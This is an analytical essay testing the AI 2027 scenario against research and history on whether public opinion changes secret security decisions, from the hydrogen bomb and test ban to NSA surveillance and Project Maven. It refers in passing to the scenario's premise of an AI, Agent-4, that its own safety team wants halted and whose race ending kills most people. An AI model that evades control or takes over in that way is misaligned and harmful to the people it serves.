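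In one experiment, nearly ninety current and former members of Israel's parliament were randomly assigned to read about a military crisis in which the public either favoured or opposed using force. The politicians were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it. They also expected that going against public opinion would badly hurt them politically. Since everything else in the crisis stayed the same, the experiment applies the pivotal test from the start of this report to real politicians.

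In a second set of experiments, Israeli and American citizens chose between invented parties or candidates whose policies and personal qualities varied at random. Positions on security affected their choices about as much as positions on the economy or religion, and far more than a candidate's race, gender or experience. So voters can influence security policy both by making current leaders fear their disapproval and by electing different leaders.

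Saying what you would do in an imaginary crisis is easier than doing it. The politicians were also told what the public thought about the exact decision they faced, but nobody can poll voters about a secret decision. In AI 2027, the American public doesn't know what the Oversight Committee is voting on until after the leak, and in later months it knows even less.

A determined President can defy public opinion, as George W. Bush did over the Iraq war. The war was the main issue in the 2006 midterms, and his party lost both chambers of Congress. In January 2007, he announced he was sending more than 20,000 extra troops, though about six in ten Americans were opposed. Congress passed a bill that set a timetable for leaving, but he vetoed it, and his opponents lacked the votes to override him. Bush could not run again, and the President in AI 2027 apparently isn't going to either, since the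 Vice President is the candidate in 2028.

### Can a protest change anything?

Big protests tend to happen where people are already angry, so a representative who changes position after a march might have done so anyway. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues used the weather to solve this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013).

On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party movement held rallies against taxes and government spending in hundreds of American towns. Rain kept some people at home. Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained with dry places that had been equally likely to get rain. Any later difference should come from the size of the rally, because rain that day had no other obvious way to affect how a district voted a year and a half later.

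Where it stayed dry on the day of the rallies, the local movement grew stronger, more people came to share its views, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms. Each extra protester brought in well over one extra Republican vote. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively. The rallies seem to have worked by recruiting people who then persuaded others over the nearly nineteen months before the election.

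The only protest for which AI 2027 gives a crowd size is one of 10,000 people in Washington, D.C., in late 2026. Washington has no voting members of Congress, and a representative from Ohio would learn little about Ohio voters' views from a single march there. The same 10,000 people might have had more influence on Congress if they had marched in a hundred towns. They would still have had less than a year before the committee's vote, with no federal election in that time unless they marched just before the midterms.

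How people protest also matters. Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or white vigilantes attacked, moved newspapers, speeches in Congress and public opinion towards civil rights. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. When protesters started the violence, attention turned to crime and disorder. Wasow also used rainfall during the riots of April 1968 to estimate that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

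Anti-AI campaigners are in a different position from Black Americans in the 1960s, who faced a hostile majority and were demanding rights the law already promised them. Most Americans are at least uneasy about AI. Still, Wasow's results suggest that attacks like those of April 2026 on Sam Altman's home and a councillor's house would mainly help politicians who want to talk about public order.

### Five conditions, applied to October 2027

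These studies and cases suggest five conditions that help public opinion change a decision. The evidence for them is uneven, and nobody has tested all five together.

- People care a lot about the issue. This has the most support, from Page and Shapiro and from Burstein.
- They want something definite. Every proposal in Gilens's data was one that a person could favour or oppose, so these studies say little about what happens when a crowd is angry but wants several things.
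- An election is near. The Tea Party had the midterms to work towards, and the Israeli politicians expected to be punished.
- Powerful people disagree. Voters can then help one side win, as the Democrats tried to use opposition to the Iraq war. This rests more on cases and common sense than on a measured effect.
- There is time. Gilens and Page allowed four years for a policy to appear, and the Tea Party's votes took a year and a half.

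| Condition | AI 2027 in October 2027 | Does it help the public? |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | 20% name AI as the country's top problem | Yes |
| A clear demand | People fear for their jobs, fear the AI itself, or want to go faster | No |
| A near election | About 13 months away | Not much |
| Divided elites | Legislators want to stop AI, and the committee splits 6–4 | Yes |
| Time | The vote comes within weeks of the leak | No |

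Twenty per cent is a large share, since only complaints about the government itself scored higher in Gallup's July 2026 poll. But the 20% want different things, and a government can afford to answer each complaint separately. It can send cheques to displaced workers and set up a committee to reassure people who think nobody is in charge, all without switching off Agent-4.

A campaign with one simple demand, such as "turn it off until outsiders have checked it", would be harder to satisfy with a minor concession. OpenBrain's safety team is asking for almost exactly that. In the story, the public never takes up the demand, although campaigners could get both the idea and the evidence from the leaked memo.

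The public's best chance to influence policy comes from disagreement among leaders. In the race ending, four members of the committee already want to stop using Agent-4, so public opinion would only have to persuade two more nervous members. The Israeli experiment makes this believable, but its politicians expected voters to know what they had decided, whereas the committee's votes are presumably secret.

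On the whole, the research supports AI 2027's account of October 2027. Two conditions favour the public and three work against it, so visible concessions are likely and a halt is possible but doubtful. Gilens and Page counted a policy change as a response to public opinion if it came within four years. Here that period would end in October 2031, more than a year after most people have died in the scenario's race ending.

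The public has less influence in November, although its demand for talks with China is clearer. The committee is now delighted with Agent-5, so the public has no division among leaders to exploit. With the election still a year away, one would expect the demand to be refused.

The slowdown ending is harder to reconcile with the evidence. When the President decides to race China in February 2028, the public's demand is clear, politicians are restless and the election is nine months away. Only secrecy and speed help the President resist that pressure. A White House in that position would normally look for a way to change course, and by July the treaty provides one. Judging by studies of real governments, voters probably deserve more credit for that change than Kokotajlo and colleagues give them.

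## Has the public ever changed a secret nuclear weapons programme?

Voters can't respond to a decision they have never heard of, so studies of ordinary legislation are a poor guide to a secret like Agent-4. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. A few officials and scientists developed them in secret because they feared a rival would build them first, and the public learned about them later. Pollsters have asked Americans about these weapons ever since. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 polls taken between 1938 and 1988 with the government's decisions on arms control. He found that most people wanted something quite different from what protesters wanted.

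### The atomic bomb

The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, in the Manhattan Project. More than 100,000 people worked on it, most of them without knowing what they were making. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed not to look into the project. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

Officials hardly considered public opinion while they were building the atomic bomb. Graham found only two instances where they did. In one, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, worried about how people would react to the enormous cost if the bomb didn't work. If that worry had any effect, it gave officials another reason to finish the bomb.

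According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), virtually no scientist challenged the development of the bomb before Germany's defeat in May 1945. Some did worry about what would come afterwards. From 1943 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for international control of atomic weapons. He made the case in person to Roosevelt and Churchill, but both rejected it.

Other scientists objected in the last months of the war. In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed the Franck Report, which warned of a nuclear arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. Leo Szilard, one of the seven, had already tried to reach Truman through political contacts in Kansas City, but Truman sent him to Byrnes instead. According to Graham, the meeting left Szilard thinking that policymakers were ignorant and Byrnes thinking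 that scientists were naive and arrogant. In July, Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly announced terms. The petition went through official channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

None of these scientists took their case to the press. A wartime leak would have been a serious crime and might have helped the enemy, so they could appeal only to the officials running the project.

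A 1946 survey, described in an article by Sylvia Eberhart, found that 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb. Most approved of its use against Japan. Graham argues that public opinion put international control on the President's agenda in October 1945, after five attempts by insiders had failed. But large majorities opposed sharing "the secret" with any other country, and the talks that followed at the United Nations ended without an agreement.

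Congress meanwhile wrote atomic secrecy into law. In *Liminal 1946* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein dates the change to April 1946, when senators added a category of secrets called "restricted data" to the bill that set up the Atomic Energy Commission. The public now knew that atomic bombs existed but had little chance of finding out what the government planned to build next.

### The hydrogen bomb

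In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. Some officials and scientists secretly proposed responding with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, roughly a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In October the government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, secretly recommended against it. They argued that the effort would take resources from the existing atomic programme, that nobody knew whether the bomb would work, and that a bomb so large might be a weapon of genocide.

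The scientists had changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb several times. Galison and Bernstein trace how Oppenheimer supported it during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947, and turned against it again after the Soviet test. The public heard none of this and could not read the advisers' report until the government declassified it in the 1970s. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article written soon afterwards, judged that the advisers' recommendations had been basically correct.

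The secret came out by accident in a television debate on 1 November 1949 about whether the atomic programme was too secret, according to Wellerstein's *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) and his book *Restricted Data*. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, who sat on the committee that oversaw the programme, argued that it wasn't too secret. To show why scientists couldn't be trusted to talk freely, he told viewers the "top secret" they were itching to reveal: they were trying to make a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Hardly anyone noticed until the Washington Post put the story on its front page on 18 November.

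Truman was furious. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and secretly ordered officials to release nothing more about it without his approval. He told David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that there had been so much talk and excitement since Johnson's remark that he had to go ahead. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to act, because Congress and the public strongly favoured the bomb.

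If so, public pressure pushed the decision toward building the bomb, the opposite of what people usually hope it will do. But Truman was talking to an official whose advice he was rejecting, and it was convenient to blame the public. The National Security Council had also recommended building the bomb. Time reported that Truman called the decision his alone, and that the people around him agreed on what it should be. He would probably have made the same choice if the secret had not come out, though perhaps later.

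The polls are less one-sided than Truman's remark suggests. Before the announcement, 49% of Americans wanted to try again for an agreement with Russia on the atomic bomb before trying to make a hydrogen bomb. After it, 69% wanted to try again for an agreement covering both bombs. Graham treats the rise as a change of attitude, but the second question no longer involved delaying the hydrogen bomb, which made it easier to say yes. Neither question was simply whether to build the hydrogen bomb. The polls do establish that about half the country was willing to try diplomacy first. Two of the secret advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had suggested something similar.

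An agreement with the Soviet Union might not have been possible. An essay in The New York Review of Books found no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated over building their own hydrogen bomb.

The design of the weapon stayed secret much longer than its existence. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland, who had little training in physics, worked out the main idea from interviews and encyclopedia articles, and The Progressive magazine published his drawings. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book, recounts the episode. The article did not change American weapons policy. To cast an informed vote in 1949, people would have needed to know that a decision was coming and what the advisers thought of it, and they could have known both without learning how to build a bomb.

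### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Radioactive fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the crew later died. The government could keep a bomb's design secret but not its fallout, which people in other countries could measure. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and people wrote to the White House asking for the same.

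Most Americans did not agree. In a poll that April, 71% supported going ahead with hydrogen bomb tests.

Over the next few years, citizens collected their own evidence, without needing a leak or a security clearance. From 1958, a committee of scientists and residents in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and eventually received about 300,000. The teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body absorbs like calcium. Results published in 1961 confirmed that the amount had risen with testing. *Disrupting Science*, a history of scientists' activism, describes how scientists and citizens in these years developed a way to inform the public about the health effects of testing.

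Graham found that the share of Americans with fairly detailed knowledge of fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest such rise on any nuclear issue he studied. Even so, people were willing to stop testing only if the Soviet Union did too. Across all the polls from 1946 to 1963, an average of 60% supported continued testing and 28% opposed it, while an average of 67% supported an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop.

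When pollsters asked open questions about the most important problem in the country or the election, only 1% to 5% of people named nuclear testing. About the same share named AI in Gallup's 2026 poll, so a treaty is possible even when few people rank the issue first.

The Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson made nuclear testing an issue in the 1956 presidential campaign. He sometimes proposed that America stop large tests by itself, and at other times did not make clear that he wanted the Soviet Union to stop as well. President Eisenhower attacked the idea as one-sided and won with 58% of the vote. Graham thinks Stevenson set back a test ban by asking for the version most people opposed.

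Eisenhower then moved towards a ban himself, partly because his administration's private polling found support for a mutual agreement. He also had technical and bureaucratic reasons. By 1957 the United States had learned that it could test large bombs underground, so it had less to lose by giving up tests in the air, and in 1958 Lewis Strauss, a powerful opponent of a ban, left the Atomic Energy Commission. Both superpowers stopped testing late that year.

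The pause lasted until 1961, when the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing and carried out 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days. Kennedy announced that America would resume too, at first underground, and 89% of people in one poll supported him. Pressure from the public, the military and the weapons laboratories then helped push him into atmospheric testing in 1962. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground.

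### Who deserves credit for the treaty?

The historian Lawrence Wittner considers public opinion, driven by the peace movement, the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's summary of his work, *Confronting the Bomb*. His main evidence is that arms control was most vigorous when the movement was strongest. In *Looking Back*, Wittner also credits Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the leading American group against testing. Cousins met both Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and carried messages between them during the negotiations.

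Graham agrees that public opinion mattered but disagrees about how. In his account, fear of fallout started the public debate, while support for a mutual agreement helped start the negotiations. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders, gave the final push. He criticises the campaigners because their demand for a halt to testing hid how many people would have supported a treaty. Kennedy therefore settled for a limited ban without knowing that he could have defended a complete one. He learned how popular it was from the cheers at his speeches, after the key decision.

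The two accounts can be combined. Frightening events such as the missile crisis can lead to both protests and treaties. But the crisis doesn't explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev chose a test ban as their first agreement. That proposal was available because people had been arguing about fallout for eight years. Without public opinion, tests in the atmosphere probably wouldn't have ended when they did, though Kennedy might have wanted some agreement with Khrushchev anyway.

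It had far less effect on the weapons. Gerber (2023) notes that the treaty did not prevent the development of more sophisticated ones. The United States carried out about two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing, but nearly all of these were underground and no longer put strontium in children's teeth. The movement also shrank, which Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes to exhaustion, the Vietnam War and a belief that the treaty had ended the danger. A government that removes the harm people notice may be able to continue the rest of its programme, much as a data centre's owner can respond to noise complaints by fitting quieter fans and keep the centre running.

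### Missile defence in the suburbs

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, Lyndon Johnson's defence secretary, announced Sentinel, a $5 billion system of nuclear-armed missiles meant to shoot down the missiles in a small Chinese attack. McNamara had argued for years that such systems were a waste of money. Johnson overruled him, mainly because the president feared the Republicans would campaign in 1968 on an "ABM (anti-ballistic missile) gap". Graham's polls suggest that Johnson read the voters correctly, since more people supported missile defence than opposed it in nearly every survey of the 1960s.

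The trouble began when the Army chose its sites, which included suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle. It couldn't keep these secret because it had to buy the land. At a 1969 U.S. congressional hearing, a critic of the plan reported that an Army colonel had just conceded in Chicago that the missiles planned for Libertyville, 25 miles from the city, would protect Chicago equally well if they were placed at an air base about 125 miles away in Wisconsin. Residents asked why they had to live next to nuclear warheads.

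On 29 January 1969, a week after the Army awarded a contract to build a Sentinel missile-defence site near Boston, more than 1,000 people came through a blizzard to a public meeting at Reading High School. *Sharpners Pond*, a history of the site, says they jeered the general who had come to explain the project. Within weeks the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, stopped construction. At the time, the Harvard Crimson's article *Sentinel* attributed the halt to protests from the community and Congress. In March, President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same technology but mainly protected missile silos in thinly populated states.

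The bases would almost certainly not have been moved without opposition. The protesters did not represent most Americans, or even most people who might have lived near a base. In a 1964 poll, support for a missile defence around people's own city was only about ten points lower than support for defending American cities in general. But the poll question was hypothetical, whereas the people of Reading had seen the construction contract. As with data centres, a determined local minority could win because it was objecting to construction on a particular piece of land.

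The fight then moved to the Senate. On 6 August 1969, Margaret Chase Smith's amendment to stop Safeguard tied 50–50, which defeated it. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reports that Vice President Spiro Agnew then added an unnecessary vote against. A second amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment, failed the same day by 49 votes to 51, according to the voting database Voteview.

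So the Senate came within one vote of stopping a weapon that more people supported than opposed. Graham argues that senators mistook rallies, letters and newspaper editorials, which ran heavily against missile defence, for the views of the country, and that the campaigners made the same mistake. But what the public seems to want may affect a senator's vote as much as what it tells pollsters, and only about 40% of Americans cared enough to have an opinion on the system. *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who challenge government policy, argues that this fight took large numbers of active citizens as well as expertise.

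Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972. It limited each country to two sites, though Nixon had originally wanted twelve. The National Security Archive attributes the changes in Nixon's plan to domestic and foreign pressures. The Soviet Union wanted limits too, and many scientists doubted that the system would work. Most Americans supported limits, but only 39% wanted a complete ban.

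Public opinion made the negotiations harder in one way, because neither Congress nor the public wanted to pay to defend Washington. The Soviet Union had built its defence around Moscow, and an equal treaty would have let America defend its own capital. Opposition at home did contribute to the treaty by making a large American system unlikely, but Nixon and Brezhnev had enough other reasons to sign that they probably would have done so without it.

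### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb is the nuclear case most like the leak in AI 2027. It was a small hydrogen bomb designed to kill with radiation while causing less blast damage, and the United States wanted it for use against Soviet tanks in Europe. On 6 June 1977 Walter Pincus of the Washington Post revealed that money to produce it was in the budget of the government's energy research agency, where few members of Congress had noticed it. Critics soon called the bomb a weapon that killed people and spared buildings.

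The strongest opposition came from Western Europe, where the weapon would have been used. More than a million people signed a Dutch petition against it, and the Soviet government ran its own propaganda campaign. President Carter didn't want to produce the weapon unless European governments first agreed to have it on their soil. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, faced a revolt in his own party and would accept it only if another country on the continent did too. On 7 April 1978 Carter deferred production.

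Public opinion was probably pivotal, because without the outcry Schmidt could have agreed easily and Carter would have had little reason to stop. The main complication is that Carter may have had moral objections regardless of public opinion. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later wrote that Carter did not want the world to see him as an ogre, which could reflect either a moral objection or concern for his reputation.

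The protesters won only a partial victory, because they did not stop production. Carter kept the option open by approving work on components, and in August 1981 President Reagan ordered the assembly of complete neutron warheads. He kept them in the United States, and no American president ever stationed them in Europe. Even after Carter's decision, their governments remained afraid of the protesters.

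### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement opposed a weapons build-up that was mostly public. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg drafted the movement's proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Americans had favoured this kind of mutual agreement during the test ban debate. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people rallied for it in New York. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote on it.

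The proposed nuclear freeze never happened. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was not binding and the Senate rejected a similar one. Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984.

He had changed course on talks, though. He entered office with little interest in arms control, but in May 1982 he proposed negotiations to cut long-range missiles. Graham believes the administration did this to undermine the freeze movement. The proposal came a month before the New York rally, so the rally can't have caused it, but the movement had been growing for two years. One response to the movement was a new weapons programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles that Reagan announced in March 1983. According to Graham, it succeeded politically because most people had long believed that a defence was possible, and it helped Reagan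 defeat the freeze.

Historians disagree most about why Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles. Wittner sees the agreement as another success for the movement. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal*, dates Reagan's softer line to January 1984. She attributes it to his fear of an accidental war, after a NATO exercise that Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Others credit Reagan's strategy of negotiating from strength, or Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and made the concessions. *Containing science*, a study of scientists who opposed nuclear weapons, concludes that the government consistently defeated their dissent and that the Cold War ended for unrelated reasons.

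The movement probably doesn't deserve most of the credit for the 1987 treaty, because it had been fading for several years by then and Gorbachev had recently come to power. The claim that it influenced the opening of talks in 1982 is easier to defend. Outsiders also helped in a less visible way. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes how Soviet and American physicists, one of them from an environmental group, broke a deadlock over how to verify limits on underground tests. They proposed that each country explode a bomb while teams from both measured it, and in 1988 the two governments did so.

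### Inventing a weapon and using it

In these cases, public opinion limited the testing, siting and deployment of weapons more often than it affected the decision to invent them.

| Decision | Stage | Could the public know in time? | Was public opinion pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Invention | No | No |
| Develop the hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Invention | For about ten weeks | Perhaps to the timing, in favour of the bomb |
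| Stop tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Testing | Yes | Probably |
| Move missile defences away from cities, 1969 | Siting | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Limit missile defences, 1972 | Deployment | Yes | Probably not, but it contributed |
| Defer the neutron bomb, 1978 | Production | Yes, after a leak | Probably |
| Assemble neutron bombs, 1981 | Production | Yes | No |
| Keep neutron bombs out of Europe, 1981 onwards | Deployment | Yes | Probably |
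| Propose missile talks, 1982 | Negotiation | Yes | Possibly |

Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Scientists can invent a weapon inside a laboratory, with funding that few legislators understand. But testing it in the open air spreads fallout that parents can worry about and chemists can measure. Missile bases have neighbours, and basing a weapon in Germany requires the consent of a German government that has to face voters. At each of these later stages, people outside the programme can see what is happening and have a way to refuse.

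Sweden is an important exception. It began bomb-related research in 1945, some of it secret, and by the 1950s its military wanted a bomb. The women's federation of the governing Social Democrats came out against it in 1956, the party split, and the government kept postponing a decision until public opinion had turned against the bomb. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Cost and the hope of American protection also influenced the decision, but Swedish voters could debate the bomb while their government was still deciding whether to build one. Americans had no such debate before theirs was built in 1945.

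Americans didn't always ask for restraint when they had the chance. In 1950 Congress and much of the public wanted the hydrogen bomb, and Americans favoured new nuclear tests in 1961 and missile defence in 1967. Each time, a rival had recently made an alarming advance.

Graham argues that presidents can defy a majority of 50% to 59%, but that public opinion prevails at 70% or more. He drew these thresholds from only four arms-control cases, and the tied Senate vote fits them badly.

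Even Wittner (2023) acknowledges in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* that the public's victories aren't necessarily permanent, since governments have scrapped disarmament treaties and begun a new arms race. All nine nuclear powers have resisted signing the 2017 treaty that bans their weapons.

Once invented, Agent-4 would be harder to limit than a nuclear weapon. A neutron bomb stored in the United States was of no use against tanks in Germany until a German government agreed to host it, which gave Europeans a chance to refuse. Agent-4 does its most important work in OpenBrain's own data centres, so the company doesn't need anyone else's land or consent to keep it running.

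## Has the public ever changed other secret security programmes?

A surveillance system resembles Agent-4 more closely than a missile does, because an agency can run it in its own buildings and move it to another office if people object. Since the late 1960s, Americans have objected to several secret or half-secret research, surveillance and software programmes. They often got a programme closed, but the work frequently continued elsewhere.

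### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War and admitted it in 1946, but kept its field trials secret. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after an open-air test of nerve gas. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but critics attacked chemical and biological weapons together, along with the defoliants that American forces were spraying in Vietnam. In 1969 President Nixon ordered the first major review of chemical and biological weapons policy in over fifteen years, and that November he gave up biological weapons completely.

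The writer Ed Regis suggests that the sheep deaths at Dugway helped push Nixon to renounce biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker disagrees in *Biological warfare*, his review of Regis's book in Issues in Science and Technology, and points out that the Dugway test had nothing to do with biological weapons. He thinks American planners more plausibly feared that poorer countries would copy the weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. The secret trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and a country that already had nuclear weapons stood to gain if nobody used biological ones.

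Voters may not have cared about the difference between biological and chemical weapons, so Tucker's point about the sheep isn't decisive. Nixon's decision to keep the country's chemical weapons, promising only not to use lethal ones first, is better evidence. If he had mainly been responding to the outcry over Dugway, he would have given up the nerve gas. Public criticism probably helped bring about the review, but military judgement explains its result better.

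### Telegrams and wiretaps

From 1945, American telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, later ran this programme under the name SHAMROCK. (The National Constitution Center dates its start to 1947.)

In December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans. Public demand for an investigation grew, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Foreign and Domestic Spying*, and the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church. It had up to 150 staff, and the U.S. Senate's history of the committee credits them with finding programmes that Americans had never heard of, including SHAMROCK. One staff member, L. Britt Snider, was a 30-year-old lawyer who had worked on an inquiry into the Army's domestic spying, but he recalls in *Unlucky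 SHAMROCK* that he was new to foreign intelligence. Congress started out poorly informed but learned about these programmes over many months.

The NSA shut SHAMROCK down in May 1975, after the committee had started work but before the public knew the programme existed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act followed in October 1978, nearly four years after Hersh's article. The act required the government to get warrants from a secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. Maranzani gives the votes as 246–128 in the House and 95–1 in the Senate.

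Public anger was probably pivotal to the investigation, because senators had left the agencies alone for decades. It is harder to say whether it was pivotal to the law, because the agencies had their own reason to accept it. Officials who wiretap with a warrant don't have to worry about prosecution.

Insiders could also stop a plan without public pressure. Under Nixon, the heads of nearly all the intelligence agencies approved a plan to burgle left-wing activists and monitor them electronically. It collapsed because FBI director J. Edgar Hoover opposed it.

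### A chip that people could refuse to buy

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using a secret method designed at the NSA. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key so police with legal authority could listen in. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy failed, the FBI had argued for banning encryption that police couldn't get through. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, warned the Senate in 1996 that a government able to watch all its opponents could be "the last government we ever elect".

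The administration made Clipper an official standard in February 1994 despite the controversy (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005). A few weeks later, a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans found that 80% opposed it. McCandlish (1994), in *80% of even the *NON*net public oppose Clipper (...when informed)*, told fellow campaigners to spread the word. The qualifier "when informed" is important because the pollsters had to explain the chip before asking about it. In April, campaigners delivered a petition with more than 47,000 signatures, all collected online (*Clipper Petition Delivered to White House*, 1994).

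That July, Vice President Al Gore agreed to look for alternatives to Clipper for computer and video networks. Maria Cantwell, the congresswoman who negotiated the compromise, credited "private industry and privacy groups" in a news report that Clow (1994) passed on to a mailing list. The proposal was dead by 1996, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Security researchers had found serious flaws in the chip, and technology companies feared that foreign customers would never buy a product with an American listening device in it.

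Companies probably had more influence than the petition. But they objected partly on their customers' behalf, and the scheme depended on people choosing to buy the chip. The NSA later got around this opposition by secretly weakening commercial encryption, as documents leaked in 2013 by its former contractor Edward Snowden revealed.

### Total Information Awareness

In early 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an office to develop software that would search government databases and personal records for signs of terrorist plots. It called the project Total Information Awareness. Newspapers reported on it that November, and the public was alarmed, both by the idea and by the man in charge, John Poindexter, who had been a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal in the 1980s.

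Congress cut off funding for Terrorism Information Awareness in September 2003. "The lights are out," Senator Ron Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). He also cited the discovery of a Pentagon plan for a website where people could bet on terrorist attacks.

Some of the work continued. The clause that ended the funding, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), made an exception for counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex. Within days, Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that a similar data-mining programme was continuing. The Associated Press then found, in a story carried by CBS News (*Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*), that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices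 and that Congress had left the similar programme's $64 million in place.

More than two years after the vote, Government Executive's *Controversial counter-terror program lives on* (2006) reported that lawmakers had stopped the programme "in name only". Officials had given key projects new names and moved them to a group that worked mainly for the NSA. The funding stayed intact, often under the same contracts, according to National Journal.

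Public opinion was almost certainly decisive in closing Poindexter's office, since Congress had no other strong reason to single out a small research project. Public opinion had much less effect on the research itself, though voters who had followed the debate closely would have believed they had won.

### Telephone records

On 4 October 2001 President Bush signed the first of a series of secret surveillance orders, according to an official statement reproduced by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. Under these orders the NSA began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. USA Today reported on the collection in 2006, but it continued. In June 2013 Snowden leaked a court order that proved the collection was taking place.

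In a Pew and Washington Post poll that month, 56% of Americans found the NSA's tracking of phone records acceptable. By January 2014, 53% disapproved of the agency's data collection. The same month, a federal oversight board found unanimously that the phone records programme had "not proven useful" in identifying unknown terrorists or plots, and a majority of the board thought the law didn't permit it (EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014)).

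The law behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was due to expire in June 2015, so the programme's defenders needed Congress to vote to extend it, while opponents could end the programme by blocking that vote. Congress instead passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and required the NSA to request them. Bulk collection under the old law ended on 29 November 2015, as the Department of Justice (2015) had announced.

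Snowden's leak was clearly pivotal. Public opinion contributed, but so did the expiry date, the board's report and an appeals court that had ruled the collection illegal. The programme the agency gave up also hadn't worked very well. The same week, Snowden revealed another programme, which collects foreigners' messages from American internet companies. It had far stronger defenders in the intelligence agencies, and Congress renewed the law behind it in 2018 and 2024.

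### Google's staff and Project Maven

Project Maven is the closest precedent for a dispute over AI. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 to have AI search drone footage for people and vehicles. Google joined the project that September (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed the company's role, and some employees resigned (Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018). About 4,000 employees signed a petition, according to The Next Web.

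On 1 June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Project Maven contract, but it did not promise to refuse other military work (The Intercept, 2018). It soon publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the pledge less than seven years later.

The protest barely interrupted the military's use of the software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes how Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them and planned to run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to an email obtained by The Intercept (2019). In 2020, Apple bought the company and stopped the work.

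By then Palantir, a data company, had become Maven's main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir's software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026. The public can also find out less about Maven than it could before the protest, because the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the 2018 controversy.

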